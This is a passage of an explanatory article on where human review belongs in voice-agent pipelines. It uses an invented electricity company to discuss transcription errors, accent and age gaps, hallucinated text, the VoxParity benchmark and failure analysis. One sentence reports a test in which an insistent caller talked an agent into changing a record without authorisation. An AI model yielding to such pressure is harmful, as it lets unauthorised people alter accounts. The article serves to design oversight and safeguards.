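# Where human review belongs in automated voice decisions, and which role answers for them

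## What is an automated voice decision, and where can a person enter it?

An automated voice decision is a choice about a person that software makes, or helps someone else make, based on what that person says aloud. The choice may be minor, such as which fault to test for on a broadband line, or serious, such as whether a household keeps its electricity. Businesses have long used keypad menus and fixed spoken commands to sort callers. Newer systems, called voice agents, hold an open conversation and act on it. *Almost Human, Except When It Matters* (Mangla, 2026) lists agents on live phone lines that move money, refill prescriptions, cancel care, dispatch help and close accounts.

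The voice decision pipeline is the chain of steps between the caller's speech and the result. A person enters it at a review point, a defined place where somebody (the reviewer) examines a case and can change what happens next. That ability is the more important part of the definition, because someone who reads every case but can't alter any of them isn't reviewing them.

An invented electricity company serves as the example here. Its phone agent handles 10,000 calls a month, using a speech model from a vendor. The agent agrees payment plans with customers who have fallen behind, schedules disconnections, and registers customers who depend on medical equipment. Similar products are on sale. According to destinationCRM's *Teneo.ai Launches AI Agents for Utilities*, Teneo.ai offers utilities voice agents that negotiate payment plans on overdue accounts.

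### One call, six steps

Suppose a customer in arrears calls and ends by saying, "Go ahead and schedule the disconnection for Friday, then," while a medical monitor beeps behind her. This is one of Mangla's test scenarios, based on the rules of Ofgem, the British energy regulator. The right action is to put the disconnection on hold. The beep is a protective cue, a sound that should change the action even though the words stay the same.

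1. Audio capture. The line takes in the sound, suppresses echo and noise, and estimates when the caller has started and stopped speaking. If noise suppression strips out the beep here, no later step can recover it.
2. Speech recognition. Software turns the recorded speech into a written transcript. A beep is not a word, so it will usually be missing from the text even if it survived step 1.
3. Extraction of intent and facts. From the words, software picks out what the caller wants (a disconnection) and the details (this account, this Friday). Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Voice Agents*, a survey of the field, point out that one wrong name or number can alter the whole operation even when every other word is right. They also separate recognising a voice from establishing that the speaker may give the instruction.
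4. Decision rule. A fixed rule, or a language model with a written policy in front of it, chooses what to do. What comes out is a tool call: the name of an operation with its blanks filled in, such as "schedule disconnection, account so-and-so, Friday".
5. Action. Another system executes the tool call, and a job appears in the field crew's calendar. Or it doesn't. Services time out and reject requests, so sending an instruction is poor evidence that anything changed.
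6. Record. The company stores some mixture of recording, transcript, tool call and result. Anyone who later hears a complaint has only this to work from.

At some point in the chain, other systems begin to rely on a guess about what the caller meant. Xu and colleagues call this point the commitment boundary. A correction made before it takes almost no work, but a later one requires somebody to undo what has already been done. The boundary need not fall at the end of the caller's sentence, since some voice models prepare tool calls while the caller is still talking. If she adds "no, sorry, the Friday after", the first request may already be waiting to be sent.

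Xu and colleagues identify three useful places to contain an error: before the system sends the request, after it observes the result, and before it tells the caller that the job is done. The invented company's agent only *schedules* disconnections, so there may also be days before the crew arrives when a person could cancel with little disruption. A missed medical registration provides no such period. If the agent fails to notice that a caller depends on a ventilator, it issues no tool call, so a reviewer who approves tool calls will never see the case.

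### When one model does several of the steps

The six steps are easiest to see in a cascade, a pipeline in which the deciding model reads a transcript rather than the audio. OpenAI's developer guide *Voice agents* recommends this "chained" design for inspecting the text between stages, for instance to run policy checks before the agent replies. A reviewer can compare the transcript with the recording to see whether an error arose in speech recognition or later. However, each stage adds delay, and converting the sound to text loses tone and overlapping speech.

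An audio-native model chooses the action directly from the audio, so steps 2, 3 and 4 happen inside one model. OpenAI's *Realtime conversations* describes this as voice-to-voice interaction without an intermediate speech-to-text step, which gives the model more information about tone and inflection. Without that step, there is also one less place to look for an error. When such a model books the wrong date, an outsider may have no way to tell whether the error was in recognizing the day, interpreting the request or applying the policy.

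Developers can still ask for a transcript, but it could easily mislead a company. For OpenAI's audio-native models, a separate recognition model produces the transcript while the main model runs, so the text may arrive after the reply. OpenAI's reference pages also warn that it may diverge from the main model's interpretation. The software documentation, *Class RealtimeAudioConfig.Input.Transcription*, lists transcription as off by default and tells developers to treat the output as guidance. OpenAI's *Transcribing User Audio with a Separate Realtime Request* (2025) gives the example of a caller whose words were transcribed as "I had otoo accident" while the voice model correctly replied about an auto accident. In a forum post, *Gemini Live API*, a developer using Google's equivalent reported a worse error. He said "My wifi doesn't work", the transcript read "My wife isn't well", and the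 model answered the wifi question. His report is unverified, but it fits what OpenAI documents about its own product.

In both stories the model was right and the transcript was wrong. The reverse is the dangerous case, because the transcript can be accurate while the model's decision rested on something else. OpenAI suggests having the voice model write the transcript itself in a second request. This should reduce mismatches, but in OpenAI's examples it costs three to five times as much, even if the model reprocesses only the latest turn. The second request is also a new run with different instructions, so it does not reveal what the first run used.

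The tool call remains after the merger. Xu and colleagues treat proposing, authorising and executing an action as distinct jobs even when a single program does all three, and they think an explicit authorisation boundary remains valuable for consequential actions whatever the model's design. An audio-native line can therefore still stop between steps 4 and 5 and wait for a person. That person needs the recording, because the text "schedule disconnection, Friday" does not record a beep.

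A buyer can't always tell which design it has bought. By Mangla's test, a system is audio-native if the model that chooses the tools receives the sound, and a cascade if that model receives only text, whatever the vendor calls the product. OpenAI's GPT-Live, for example, talks and listens at once but delegates reasoning and tool use to a separate backend, which can be a company's existing text workflow. That combination looks like a cascade by Mangla's test, however fluid it sounds to the caller. Accuracy doesn't settle which design to prefer. *From Text to Voice* (2026) compared the two on tool-calling tasks in synthetic speech and found that neither was consistently better; with one Google model, the cascade led by 0.9 points.

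### Informing, proposing, carrying out

How much a person can do also depends on how much the organisation lets the software do on its own. Virgin Media O2, a British telecoms company, has systems at both ends of this range. Its tool Lumi analyses customer calls as they happen and gives the human adviser prompts, but the adviser makes the decision. Since September 2026 the company has also used a voice agent to handle routine broadband faults without an adviser, according to Mobile News' *Virgin Media O2 puts AI voice bot on broadband support calls*. Callers who need more help can still reach a human adviser. EconoTimes' *Virgin Media O2 Begins Gradual AI Voice Agent Rollout for Broadband Calls* reports that the selected fault calls make up a small share of the company's call volume.

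Some systems fall in between and propose a decision for a person to confirm. Xu and colleagues cite a voice agent for prehospital assessment, which asks patients structured questions before they reach hospital and has a clinician confirm the results. An emergency line could work the same way, with software suggesting a priority and a call-taker sending the ambulance. The call-taker's confirmation is useful only if she has evidence of her own. In a test scenario from *Real-Time Voice AI Hears but Does Not Listen* (2026), a 911 dispatcher calls back a caller who insists, in tears, that nothing is wrong. A call-taker who saw only a transcript of the words would miss the crying and have no reason to send anyone.

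A system meant only to propose can end up deciding, even if nobody changes the software. Suppose a system ranks 300 recorded job interviews and leaves the shortlist to a recruiter. If the recruiter has time to open only the top twenty, the ranking alone decides the outcome for the other 280 applicants. Whether a system proposes or decides therefore depends on which cases a person examines, and you can't learn that from the product description.

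### Four ways for a person to be involved

| Form of involvement | When the person acts | What the person can still change |
|---|---|---|
| Approval before action | The action waits for a yes | The whole decision |
| Live monitoring with power to stop | During the call | The rest of the call, and any action not yet sent |
| Review after the event or on appeal | After the action, on selected calls or at the caller's request | Whatever is still reversible, and the remedy |
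| Review of aggregate results | Over weeks or months, across many calls | The rule, the model or the staffing, for future callers |

The literature has shorter names for some of these, but sources define them differently. AI Forum's *Define Human Oversight Points*, guidance from New Zealand, uses "human-in-the-loop" for a person who approves each decision, "human-on-the-loop" for one who monitors in real time, and "human-in-command" for shaping more broadly how an organisation uses a system over time. Kandikatla and Radeljić (2025), in *AI and Human Oversight*, use the same three terms, but their example of human-in-command is a researcher who approves, modifies or rejects a system's predictions in a clinical trial, which is human-in-the-loop under the New Zealand definitions. A contract that promises "a human in command" could therefore mean that a person is on every call, or only that people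 meet each quarter to discuss how the system is used.

Requiring approval before the system acts gives the reviewer the most control but takes the most time. Kandikatla and Radeljić concede that the added delay can hinder urgent decisions. That objection is serious for an emergency line but weak when the disconnection is days away.

Google's Duplex, an agent that phoned restaurants to book tables, relied on live monitoring. Shivam's *Why human oversight remains crucial as AI agents become more autonomous* describes how experienced operators supervised the system in each new domain until its quality was good enough, and how the software signalled for an operator when it could not finish a task. In 2019, a person began about a quarter of Duplex calls, and a person had to intervene in 15 per cent of those the software began. These figures are old and cover a narrow task, but they give a sense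 of how much staffing an "automated" call can involve.

Two New York utilities, NYSEG and Rochester Gas and Electric, offer an example of review after the event, though there software reviews calls that human agents handled. Their system, CALL IQ, is used to find unresolved issues and coach staff, and it cannot change a bill or an account. Fingerlakes1.com (2026), in *NYSEG, RG&E disclose $9,160 in CALL IQ AI charges*, reports that it analyses only selected calls after they end and excludes those handled by outside contractors, although the launch announcement had described a tool for every call. It works from transcripts, while the companies keep the voice recordings for six years plus the current one. For somebody contesting an automated decision, the selection of calls would determine whether anyone is likely to look at theirs unprompted, and the retention of recordings would determine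 whether there is still audio to replay.

Aggregate review catches patterns that no single call reveals, such as a rise in disconnections among callers from one district. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) call this systemic oversight and distinguish it from real-time oversight because the people who do it need different information and powers. Systemic overseers retrain or redesign the system rather than change individual outputs. The researchers add that a real-time overseer who finds a risk she can't fix should be able to refer it to the systemic overseers.

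### Doing the task and answering for the outcome

Whichever form a company chooses, someone has to do the reviewing and someone has to answer for whether it works. The responsible role carries out a task. The accountable role is the single role that must answer for an outcome and has the authority to change what produces it. At the electricity company, the employee who checks proposed disconnections might hold the responsible role. The manager who sets how many cases she gets in an hour, and who can stop the agent from booking disconnections at all, would be accountable for wrongful ones. Gaube and colleagues stress that these are roles and not people. In a small firm, one person may hold both.

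The word "single" matters because two overseers can each assume that the other is watching. Gaube and colleagues worked through a hiring case with two formally designated overseers, and writing down each one's role and decision thresholds exposed a risk that responsibility would diffuse between them.

Their framework also lists what a person needs to intervene: permission to act, the skill and willingness to do it, a correct understanding of the situation, and an intervention available in time. Without these, they warn, an organisation gives people the responsibility to prevent harm but not the means. Kandikatla and Radeljić use an existing term for the result, the "moral crumple zone", in which the person nearest the machine takes the blame for a failure that began somewhere she could not see.

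Suppose the call from the customer with the monitor went through such an arrangement, with a reviewer at the company approving every disconnection. Her screen shows the transcript and the tool call but has no button to play the recording. The transcript shows the customer agreeing to Friday, so she approves. She has done her task properly. The people who could have prevented the error are whoever decided that reviewers would work from text, and perhaps the vendor, if its product made the audio hard to retrieve. (The law calls the vendor the provider and the company the deployer, and gives each its own duties.) Before the line takes its first call, the company therefore needs to decide which steps require a person, and who is responsible if that person is missing or has no power to intervene.

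## Where do voice systems go wrong, and for whom?

The reviewer who approved the Friday disconnection worked from a transcript that left out the beep. Calls can also go wrong in other ways, and some of these problems start before the software has recognised any words.

### Poor audio and bad timing

A phone agent judges when a caller has finished speaking partly by the length of their pauses. In *Toward Fair Speech Technologies*, a survey of more than 400 studies, Lin, Tsai and colleagues (2026) explain that systems tuned to typical adult conversation cut off people who pause mid-sentence for cognitive reasons. These systems also merge or drop the speech of children and of people who talk over each other. Some words therefore never reach the recogniser, however accurate it may be. Telephone compression also degrades women's speech more than men's.

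Noise and interruptions make it harder for voice agents to complete tasks. *τ-Voice* (2026) tested agents from Google, OpenAI and xAI on tasks set by simulated customers. The agents completed 31–51% of the tasks when the audio was clean and nobody interrupted, and 26–38% with realistic noise, accents and turn-taking. A text model, GPT-5, completed 85%. These results are from March 2026, and newer agents may do better. In one of the benchmark's examples, the agent mishears a customer's name, so authentication fails and she can't continue unless the agent asks her to spell it.

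### One lost "not"

Engineers usually grade speech recognition by its word error rate, which is the number of words the software substituted, deleted or inserted, divided by the number of words spoken.

Suppose a customer tells the electricity company, "I got your second letter this morning and I've spoken to my daughter, and I do not want you to disconnect the supply on Friday." If the recogniser drops "not", it makes one error in 25 words, a word error rate of 4%, and the transcript becomes a clear instruction to disconnect the customer. A transcript that lost both "and"s and changed "second" to "seconds" and "daughter" to "doctor" would have an error rate of 16% but still lead to the right decision.

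Real transcripts show the same mismatch. Ellis, Joselowitz and colleagues (2025), in *WER is Unaware*, asked two clinicians to compare what patients said with what two commercial recognisers wrote, in 298 utterances. Some came from live calls that an automated agent had held with cataract patients after surgery, the rest from mock consultations. The clinicians judged whether each error would have changed their understanding of the patient's condition. Word error rate tracked their answers poorly, and so did measures designed to compare meaning. Most of the errors didn't matter, which is also worth knowing, since a high error rate can exaggerate the danger. But changing "there is some extra bleeding" to "there isn't some extra bleeding" takes only one word. (Several of the researchers work for the company that runs the agent, and the two clinicians at first agreed on only 79% of the cases.)

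Jiang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond WER*, measured how such errors affect clinical notes. They added background noise to 272 acted medical consultations, transcribed them with Whisper (OpenAI's freely available recogniser) and had a language model turn each transcript into a structured clinical note. Only the noise changed between runs. Mild, steady noise like that in an office or cafeteria raised the word error rate by only 0.71 percentage points, but the share of notes rated unsafe rose from 13.6% to about 27%.

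Individual errors changed what patients had reported. A patient who could climb "3 or 4 flights of stairs" before getting breathless was recorded as managing three or four steps. Pain that had lasted two hours was recorded as lasting two days. When another patient said "I don't see that larger circular rash", the transcript omitted the "don't". Background speech was far more damaging than steady noise. Even with speech at the mildest level tested, two thirds of the notes were unsafe. Physicians had checked the facts used to rate the notes, but a language model, GPT-5.2, did the rating, so I would trust the direction of these results more than the exact percentages.

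### Whose words get lost

Speech recognisers make more mistakes with some speakers than with others. In the best-known early study, Koenecke and colleagues (2020) tested five commercial systems on Black and white Americans. *Pruning for Efficiency, Paying in Fairness* (2026) gives the study's average word error rates as 35% for Black speakers and 19% for white speakers. The gap persisted when both groups said identical phrases, so it came largely from how the systems handled sound rather than from vocabulary. Later work also linked errors to the grammar of African American English, such as its habitual "be". *Toward Responsible ASR for African American English Speakers* (Cunningham, Adjagbodjou and colleagues, 2025) found only 44 papers on fairness for these speakers and similar communities that met its criteria, and only two came from linguistics.

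Those 2020 systems are long out of date. The most useful comparison of current ones is *Do LLM Decoders Listen Fairly?* (Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and colleagues, 2026), which tested nine openly available recognisers on about 43,000 English utterances. In one of its datasets, Fair-Speech, people in the United States read the same set of sentences, which again rules out vocabulary as the cause. The other, Common Voice 24, is crowdsourced, and speakers report their own accent. The table gives word error rates for two of the nine recognisers.

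| Speakers compared | Dataset | Whisper-large-v3 | Qwen3-ASR-1.7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black / white | Fair-Speech | 10.2% / 9.4% | 8.5% / 2.8% |
| Indian accent / Canadian accent | Common Voice 24 | 19.0% / 3.6% | 7.8% / 4.6% |
| Aged 46–65 / 18–22 | Fair-Speech | 11.4% / 5.0% | 2.8% / 3.5% |
| Men / women | Fair-Speech | 9.0% / 6.8% | 6.8% / 3.1% |
| First language English / Mandarin | Fair-Speech | 8.2% / 3.8% | 5.1% / 4.6% |

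Black speakers had the highest error rate of any ethnic group with all nine recognisers. For Whisper-large-v3, the difference from white speakers is within the margin of error, but this isn't a strong reason to choose it, because Qwen's model makes fewer mistakes with both groups. A small gap can mean that a system works badly for everyone. An older recogniser in the same test had one of the smallest relative gaps, with error rates of 41.6% for Black speakers and 26.3% for white speakers. A buyer needs the error rate for each group as well as the ratio between them.

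In the first-language row, native English speakers unexpectedly did worse. Ginjala and colleagues attribute this to the dataset, whose native English speakers are disproportionately Black and Native American. Other research finds the opposite. *Pruning for Efficiency, Paying in Fairness* cites work showing that Whisper is more accurate for native than for non-native speech, and Lin and colleagues cite a 2025 finding that commercial recognisers transcribe second-language speakers less accurately in automatically scored job interviews. A recruiter who ranks candidates from those transcripts is therefore partly ranking them by accent.

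Accuracy that is even across accents on clean recordings can also become uneven on a noisy line. Qwen's model had the most even accuracy across accents in the clean test. With moderate noise, its error rate for Indian accents rose from 7.8% to 11.3%, while the rate for Canadian accents fell slightly. All these figures come from read speech. People phoning about a debt hesitate, restart sentences and change their minds, so error rates on real calls are probably higher.

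For some callers the problem is much larger than anything in the table. *TRIDENT* (2025), which proposes a system for emergency calls in the Caribbean, cites an 89% word error rate for Whisper Large on Jamaican Patois. A smaller Whisper model trained on Patois recordings had a rate of 30%. Callers with dysarthria, a group of disorders that affect control of the muscles used in speech, also face high error rates. *Benchmarking Commercial Speech Recognition and Multimodal Large Language Models on Dysarthric Speech* (2025) reports that earlier studies often found rates above 30% in moderate cases and above 60% in severe ones.

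Speech recognition is often less accurate for children and older people. *Back to Basics* (2026) explains that working-age adults dominate the recordings used for training and testing, while children have higher voices and less regular rhythm, and older people may be quieter, hoarser or slower. *KIRA* (2026) tested seven off-the-shelf recognisers on 3,027 recordings of children and found word error rates from 13.9% to 38.1%; further training on children's speech brought the best one down to 8.8%. In *WildElder* (2025), a study of older Chinese speakers, accuracy was fairly steady from age 70 to 85 and then dropped markedly. *Challenges in Automatic Speech Recognition for Adults with Cognitive Impairment* (2026) found Whisper less accurate for older adults with dementia and linked the errors to quieter and less steady voices. *GigaSpeechBench* (2026), which tests English and Chinese, still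 finds an accuracy gap for both children and older adults.

The electricity company keeps a register of customers who depend on medical equipment. These customers are likely to be older or ill, and they are among the callers whose words the company's speech recogniser is most likely to get wrong. An average over all 10,000 calls wouldn't show this problem.

The averages also don't show which words went missing. *Beyond WER* (2026), a study of accented speech that shares its short title with the clinical one, notes that few researchers report whether names and other key terms are transcribed correctly. It also cites a finding that Whisper correctly transcribes only 56% of disfluent words, the "um"s and false starts. Second-language learners use such fillers more than twice as often as native speakers. Deleting them makes a transcript easier to read, but a caller who answers "um... yes, I suppose"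 when asked to agree to a disconnection has not agreed in the same way as one who answers "yes".

### Words nobody said

Recognisers also transcribe speech that never took place, an error researchers call hallucination. The part of Whisper that writes the text works like a language model guided by the audio, so when the audio contains little information, it tends to produce a plausible sentence anyway.

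The first widely cited evidence of harm came from another study by Koenecke and colleagues, in 2024. They used Whisper to transcribe more than 13,000 clips from recordings made for research on aphasia, a language disorder that often follows a stroke. About 1% of the transcripts contained whole phrases or sentences that nobody had spoken. Of those, 38% included something harmful, such as violence or a made-up association between people. Invented text was more common for speakers with longer silences, which are a symptom of aphasia, so the rate for a particular caller can be well above the 1% average.

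Invented text is common when a recording contains no speech. A 2025 study by Barański and colleagues, summarised in *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* (2026), found that Whisper large-v3 produced text for 40.3% of non-speech recordings. In *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination*, Zolkepli (2026) found that the same model wrote words on 61.9% of clips of plain room tone, 97.0% of music clips and 89.9% of clips of other sounds. *Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders* (2026) reports rates from 63% to 95% for that model, depending on the collection of noises. These rates differ partly because researchers count different things. If a lone full stop counts, every OpenAI version that Zolkepli tested produced output on every clip without speech.

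Zolkepli also searched existing speech collections for two unmistakable signs of invented text, long runs of repetition and words where a separate detector found no voice. They appeared in 54.7% of clips from unedited YouTube audio and 0.39% of clips from recorded conference calls. A utility's calls presumably fall somewhere between, because they can have a television on in the background and long gaps while somebody looks for a bill. Each call also contains many clips, so the software has many chances to invent something.

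Choosing a different product won't necessarily help. *Whisper-Aware LLM* (2026) tested several newer recognisers, including Qwen3-ASR and Seed-ASR, on noise, and they produced text for 25% to 36% of the files. Developers have also trained several other recognisers on transcripts that Whisper produced. They filter out the invented sentences before training, but Zolkepli argues that this removes the examples from which the new model could have learned to output nothing.

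Training a speech recogniser not to write words when nobody is speaking can make it miss real speech. One Malay version of Whisper, trained on extra recordings without speech, wrote words on only 16.7% of the room-tone clips. But it transcribed just 41.1% of short phrases that people had spoken, against 69.8% for the ordinary large-v3, so it had mostly learned to write less. To fix this, Zolkepli trained the model to transcribe short phrases when they were spoken and to leave out the same phrases when they weren't. His best version wrote words on only 2.4% of the room-tone clips and transcribed 82.7% of the spoken phrases, although it still wrote words for 47.8% of other recordings without a voice.

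How often a transcription system invents words can also depend on the speaker's accent. Ginjala and colleagues counted 495 words that Whisper-large-v3 had inserted across 511 utterances in Indian-accented English. Most were repetition or grammatical padding, but about 9% changed the meaning. For example, "Perhaps you should just grow sea monkeys" became "perhaps we should just go and see what happens". Because that sentence makes sense, an employee who reads it has no reason to play the recording.

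### The wrong person or the wrong request

A voice agent can transcribe speech correctly but attribute it to the wrong speaker. For example, someone else in the room says "just cancel it", and the agent treats this as the account holder's instruction. *Evaluating Real-Time Voice Agents* (2026), a survey of tests, describes one benchmark in which the caller talks to herself, talks to somebody else, or hands over the phone. Sometimes the agent should do nothing, even if it has picked the correct tool for the words it heard. The survey also describes a test in which an insistent caller got an agent to change a record without authorisation.

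Software is not good at telling who is speaking from the voice alone, either. *Three Invisible Failure Modes in Speech-Based Age Estimation for Child Safety* (2026) tested how well models estimate children's ages from recordings. In one test, Google's Gemini was off by 1.5 years on average, while answering "seven" for every child would have been off by only 1.1. A voice agent should not be relied on to notice when a child calls the electricity company about a parent's account.

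### The same words with a different sound

These failures all involve what was said or who said it. But in the case of the beeping monitor, a system can transcribe every word correctly and still take the wrong action. Mangla built the VoxParity benchmark to measure this kind of failure and ran it on 28 audio-native systems from 11 vendors in September 2026.

The benchmark has 183 scenarios from 14 sectors, including utilities, banking, healthcare and emergency services. In each scenario, the caller's words stay the same while the audio changes, and in nearly all of them the correct tool call changes too. For example, a sports bet may come in an adult's voice or a child's, and a routine radio check may or may not have a faint mayday underneath. Systems are scored mechanically on whether they make the right tool call with the right details, with partial credit for some acceptable alternatives.

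A high score isn't enough to show that a system used the sound, since it might have guessed well from the words. Mangla therefore devised the words-only null test. Each system does the task twice, once with the audio and once with the exact transcript, and the difference is what hearing the call added. He then subtracts the same difference for a text-reading cascade:

gain = (system's score with audio − its score with text) − (cascade's score with audio − its score with text)

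The cascade gained almost nothing from the audio, as expected, with a difference of about 0.01. Of the 23 systems that could also run on text, 11 passed, meaning their gain was above zero after a correction for testing many systems at once. Only one of the seven production realtime agents among the 23 passed, and neither OpenAI system did. The median score of all 28 systems on calls with an audible cue was 0.34, the same as the cascade's. A company could pay for an audio-native line and get decisions no better than it would from one that reads transcripts.

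The systems also miss needed protection more often than they intervene unnecessarily. On protective calls, where the sound requires protection but the words suggest a routine request, they carried out the routine request 41% of the time. On clean versions of the calls, they took an unnecessary protective step 12% of the time. The text-reading cascade did worse, at 58% and 15%. Some of this imbalance is built into the test, because the words on a protective call always suggest the wrong action. Hearing the audio instead of reading the transcript cut the dangerous errors by 12 points without increasing unnecessary interventions.

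In the disconnection case, all four leading systems identified the medical monitor's beep when asked what they could hear, but three of them scheduled the disconnection anyway. Of all 28 systems, 20 scheduled it and none applied the hold. Mangla estimates that perfect hearing would raise the four leading systems' scores by only 0.04, while perfect decisions about what they already hear would add 0.28.

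Whether a cue gets ignored depends partly on how dramatic it is. When the leaders recognised panic, gasping or grief, they acted on the words alone 6% of the time, compared with 52% when they recognised a quieter state, such as confusion, resignation or tears over a debt. One caller says through sobs, "I can do forty dollars today. That's everything I have until Friday." All four identified the sobbing, but three took the payment. The electricity company's payment-plan agent would get calls like this every day.

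Written instructions seem to help. On emotional calls, the leading systems beat the text-only baseline only when the scenario stated what to do about the caller's state, and then by a clear margin. When Mangla gave one Gemini model both a written rule and a description of the voice, correct actions rose from 40% to 83% on emotional calls whose scenarios had originally stated no rule. However, the description came from the script used to generate the audio, and real calls have no such script.

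There are good reasons to be cautious about these findings. VoxParity has a single author, and nearly all the speech is synthetic, with one Gemini voice in 298 of the 309 scored clips. Another Gemini model approved most of the clips without any human rating, and it agreed with people on only a third of the clips that both had rated. The human comparison comes from about 20 unpaid volunteers. They carried out the routine request on 18% of protective calls, but they knew from the game that the voice mattered and hadn't seen the written policy. The benchmark scores only the agent's first turn, although scoring a follow-up turn instead barely changed the results of the null test. Mangla planned only that test's verdicts as confirmatory. The direction of the errors, the contrast between quiet and dramatic states, and the estimate about hearing and deciding all come from analyses he chose after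 seeing the data.

I think the disconnection result shows that systems can recognise a sound and ignore it. I wouldn't use the 41% to predict how many of the electricity company's own calls will go wrong.

### How an error travels

An error in one step usually carries into the next. If a customer asks not to be disconnected on Friday and speech recognition drops the "not", every later step can work correctly on the wrong input. The extraction step reads a request to disconnect. The decision rule finds that the account is in arrears and that the customer has asked for Friday. The scheduling system accepts the tool call because the account number and date are valid. The company is left with a consistent but false record that the customer asked to be disconnected.

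Transcription errors can also multiply in later steps. Jiang and colleagues found that mild steady noise added about 273 errors in the clinical facts for every 100 word errors it added. One misheard word can affect a symptom, its severity and the recommendation that follows.

A check later in the pipeline can miss transcription errors unless it has something other than the transcript to check against. Jiang and colleagues added a second pass that deleted anything in the note without an exact supporting quotation from the transcript. In the heaviest steady noise, the share of unsafe notes fell from about 40% to 33%, but the pass could not catch errors already in the transcript. Stable urgency levels can also hide worsening notes. In steady noise, the urgency level assigned to each patient matched the one from the clean recording more than 91% of the time, even as the notes got worse, so a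 manager who monitored only urgency levels would have missed the problem.

### Which failures leave a sign

A reviewer can act only on cases that reach her, so it matters whether a failure leaves any sign during the call.

| Failure | What someone could notice without replaying the audio |
|---|---|
| Misheard name or account number | Authentication fails, or the caller repeats herself |
| Action rejected or timed out | An error message, or no confirmation |
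| Caller cut off mid-sentence | A restart or complaint, if she keeps trying |
| Text invented over silence | Possibly a warning in the recogniser's own scores |
| Lost "not", or hours turned into days | Usually nothing, because the sentence still makes sense |
| Wrong speaker | Nothing, if the transcript runs the voices together |
| Sound missing from the transcript | Nothing |
| Sound recognised but ignored | Nothing in the tool call |
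| Medical registration never made | Nothing, because there is no tool call |

Most failures near the top interrupt the call, which irritates the caller but gives the company a chance to notice. The worst failures in this section come from lower down, and they occur in calls that seem to have gone well.

Confidence scores can catch some invented text, but only if the company's software keeps them. Whisper, for example, estimates how likely it is that a clip contains no speech, and how probable its chosen words were. Zolkepli points out that vLLM, a common program for running models in production, has no settings for filtering on these scores. Deleted words are harder to catch because the recogniser scores only the words it writes. A missing "not" has no score of its own, and the words on either side of it may have been perfectly clear.

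Low confidence scores can also flag the wrong callers. Cunningham, Mensah and colleagues (2026) argue in *Decolonizing Linguistic Policies in Automated Speech Recognition* that someone in Nairobi who mixes Swahili and English may get lower scores simply because the model has seen few such sentences. Their paper is conceptual and doesn't measure the effect. If they are right, a company that sends every low-confidence call to a person will delay some callers whose words the system recognized correctly, while a fluent transcript that is missing a "not" goes through without review.

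## How are the places for human review found before launch?

The most dangerous failures on a voice line can leave no sign during the call, so a company can't count on alarms to find them. It has to work out where they could happen before the first customer rings. Safety engineers already do this for aircraft and nuclear plants, and several of their methods suit a phone line. For the electricity company, the work has six parts:

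1. Map every step of the call and every handover, including handovers to people who never hear the call.
2. List each decision, and how long somebody could still undo it.
3. Ask how each step could fail, including by not happening at all.
4. Estimate how much harm each failure would do, how often, and to whom.
5. Write down the safeguards that already exist.
6. Place a review where a person could still detect the failure and still stop the harm.

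A person who meets one of the conditions in step 6 often doesn't meet another. For example, a crew member on the doorstep can stop a disconnection but hasn't heard the customer's call, while a reviewer who plays the recording a month later hears the medical monitor too late to keep the power on.

### Mapping the call and what can be undone

People who work on the same process tend to picture it differently. *Application of failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) to improve medication safety* describes how a team at a Sri Lankan teaching hospital mapped the way medicines were dispensed. Each member first sketched the steps alone, and the team then merged the sketches into a map that everyone accepted. The electricity company could ask the same of a call adviser, an engineer, the person who keeps the medical register and someone from the field crew. If the software team drew the map alone,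 it would probably end at the tool call. The crew member may be the only one who knows that the job sheet gives an address and a time but nothing about who lives there.

With the map in hand, the company can ask of each decision who could reverse it and until when.

| Decision | Who could undo it, and until when | What remains afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Agree a payment plan | An adviser, at any time | Perhaps a bank charge, which the company can refund |
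| Schedule a disconnection | Anyone with access to the crew's calendar, until the crew cuts the supply | Any injury while the power was off |
| Leave a medical dependency unregistered | Anyone who notices, until the next disconnection or power cut | The same injury |

The last row is in the table because nobody consciously makes that decision. The disconnection in the middle row can injure a customer whose ventilator stops. Restoring the supply doesn't undo that injury, though an engineer might call the disconnection reversible because a crew can do that within hours.

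Specialists rarely have time to sit through all of this. *Towards Integrating Fairness Transparently in Industrial Applications* (Dodwell, Flynn and colleagues, 2020) proposes a way around the problem for machine-learning projects at large companies. Legal, privacy and personnel experts would answer a set of questions in advance, such as which outcomes always carry risk, and the system would show project managers the relevant answers at each stage. A manager who moves a project on has then weighed the risk and answers for that decision. The researchers, who worked at the telecoms company AT&T, also warned that staff will ignore a process that is too cumbersome. The paper reports no trial of the system. It also concerns decisions during development, such as whether to collect more data, and a live phone line needs a similar exercise for decisions about individual callers.

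### Different amounts of automation at different steps

The question "should we automate this call?" covers several jobs. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) divides automation into four functions: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision and carrying it out. Within one system, each function can have a different level of automation, from fully manual to fully automatic.

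On the electricity company's line, software might capture the audio, transcribe it and book the crew without help, while a person decides whether to disconnect. For a payment plan, software could do all four steps, including the decision. The company's reviewers would then work only on disconnection decisions.

Parasuraman and colleagues judge each arrangement mainly by its effect on the performance of the people who work with it, and then by the system's reliability and the consequences of its errors. They put people first because automation changes a person's job as well as removing part of it. A reviewer who only approves disconnections never speaks to a customer, and may forget what a worried caller sounds like. Jamieson and Skraaning agree with Kaber that models like this one may not describe how operators behave in complex real systems. The four functions are still a useful checklist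 for the map, but the company can't use them to predict how its reviewers will perform.

The alternative is to rate the system as a whole. Kandikatla and Radeljić rate how much a model influences a decision and how serious a wrong decision would be, each as low, medium or high. The two ratings together determine the form of oversight. A loan-approval model rates high on both, so a loan officer keeps the final decision. A hospital's appointment scheduler has medium influence and low consequences, so it runs by itself under supervision. Both examples are illustrations, and the researchers did not test the scheme in use.

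The electricity company's phone line resembles both examples. If the company rated the whole line, disconnections would make it high risk, and a person would have to decide every payment plan too. Rating each decision separately avoids this, but would still leave some cases unsettled because a "medium" rating in the scheme allows either approval before action or supervision from a distance.

### Scoring failures, and why the product misleads

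Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) is the best-known method for the middle parts of the list. Rismani, Dobbe and Moon (2024), in *From Silos to Systems*, trace such methods to military technology in the 1940s and to the Apollo missions. A failure mode is one particular way for a step to go wrong. The team gives each failure mode three scores from 1 to 10:

- severity, for how bad the effect would be;
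- occurrence, for how often the failure is likely to happen;
- detection, for how hard it would be to catch (so a 10 is bad).

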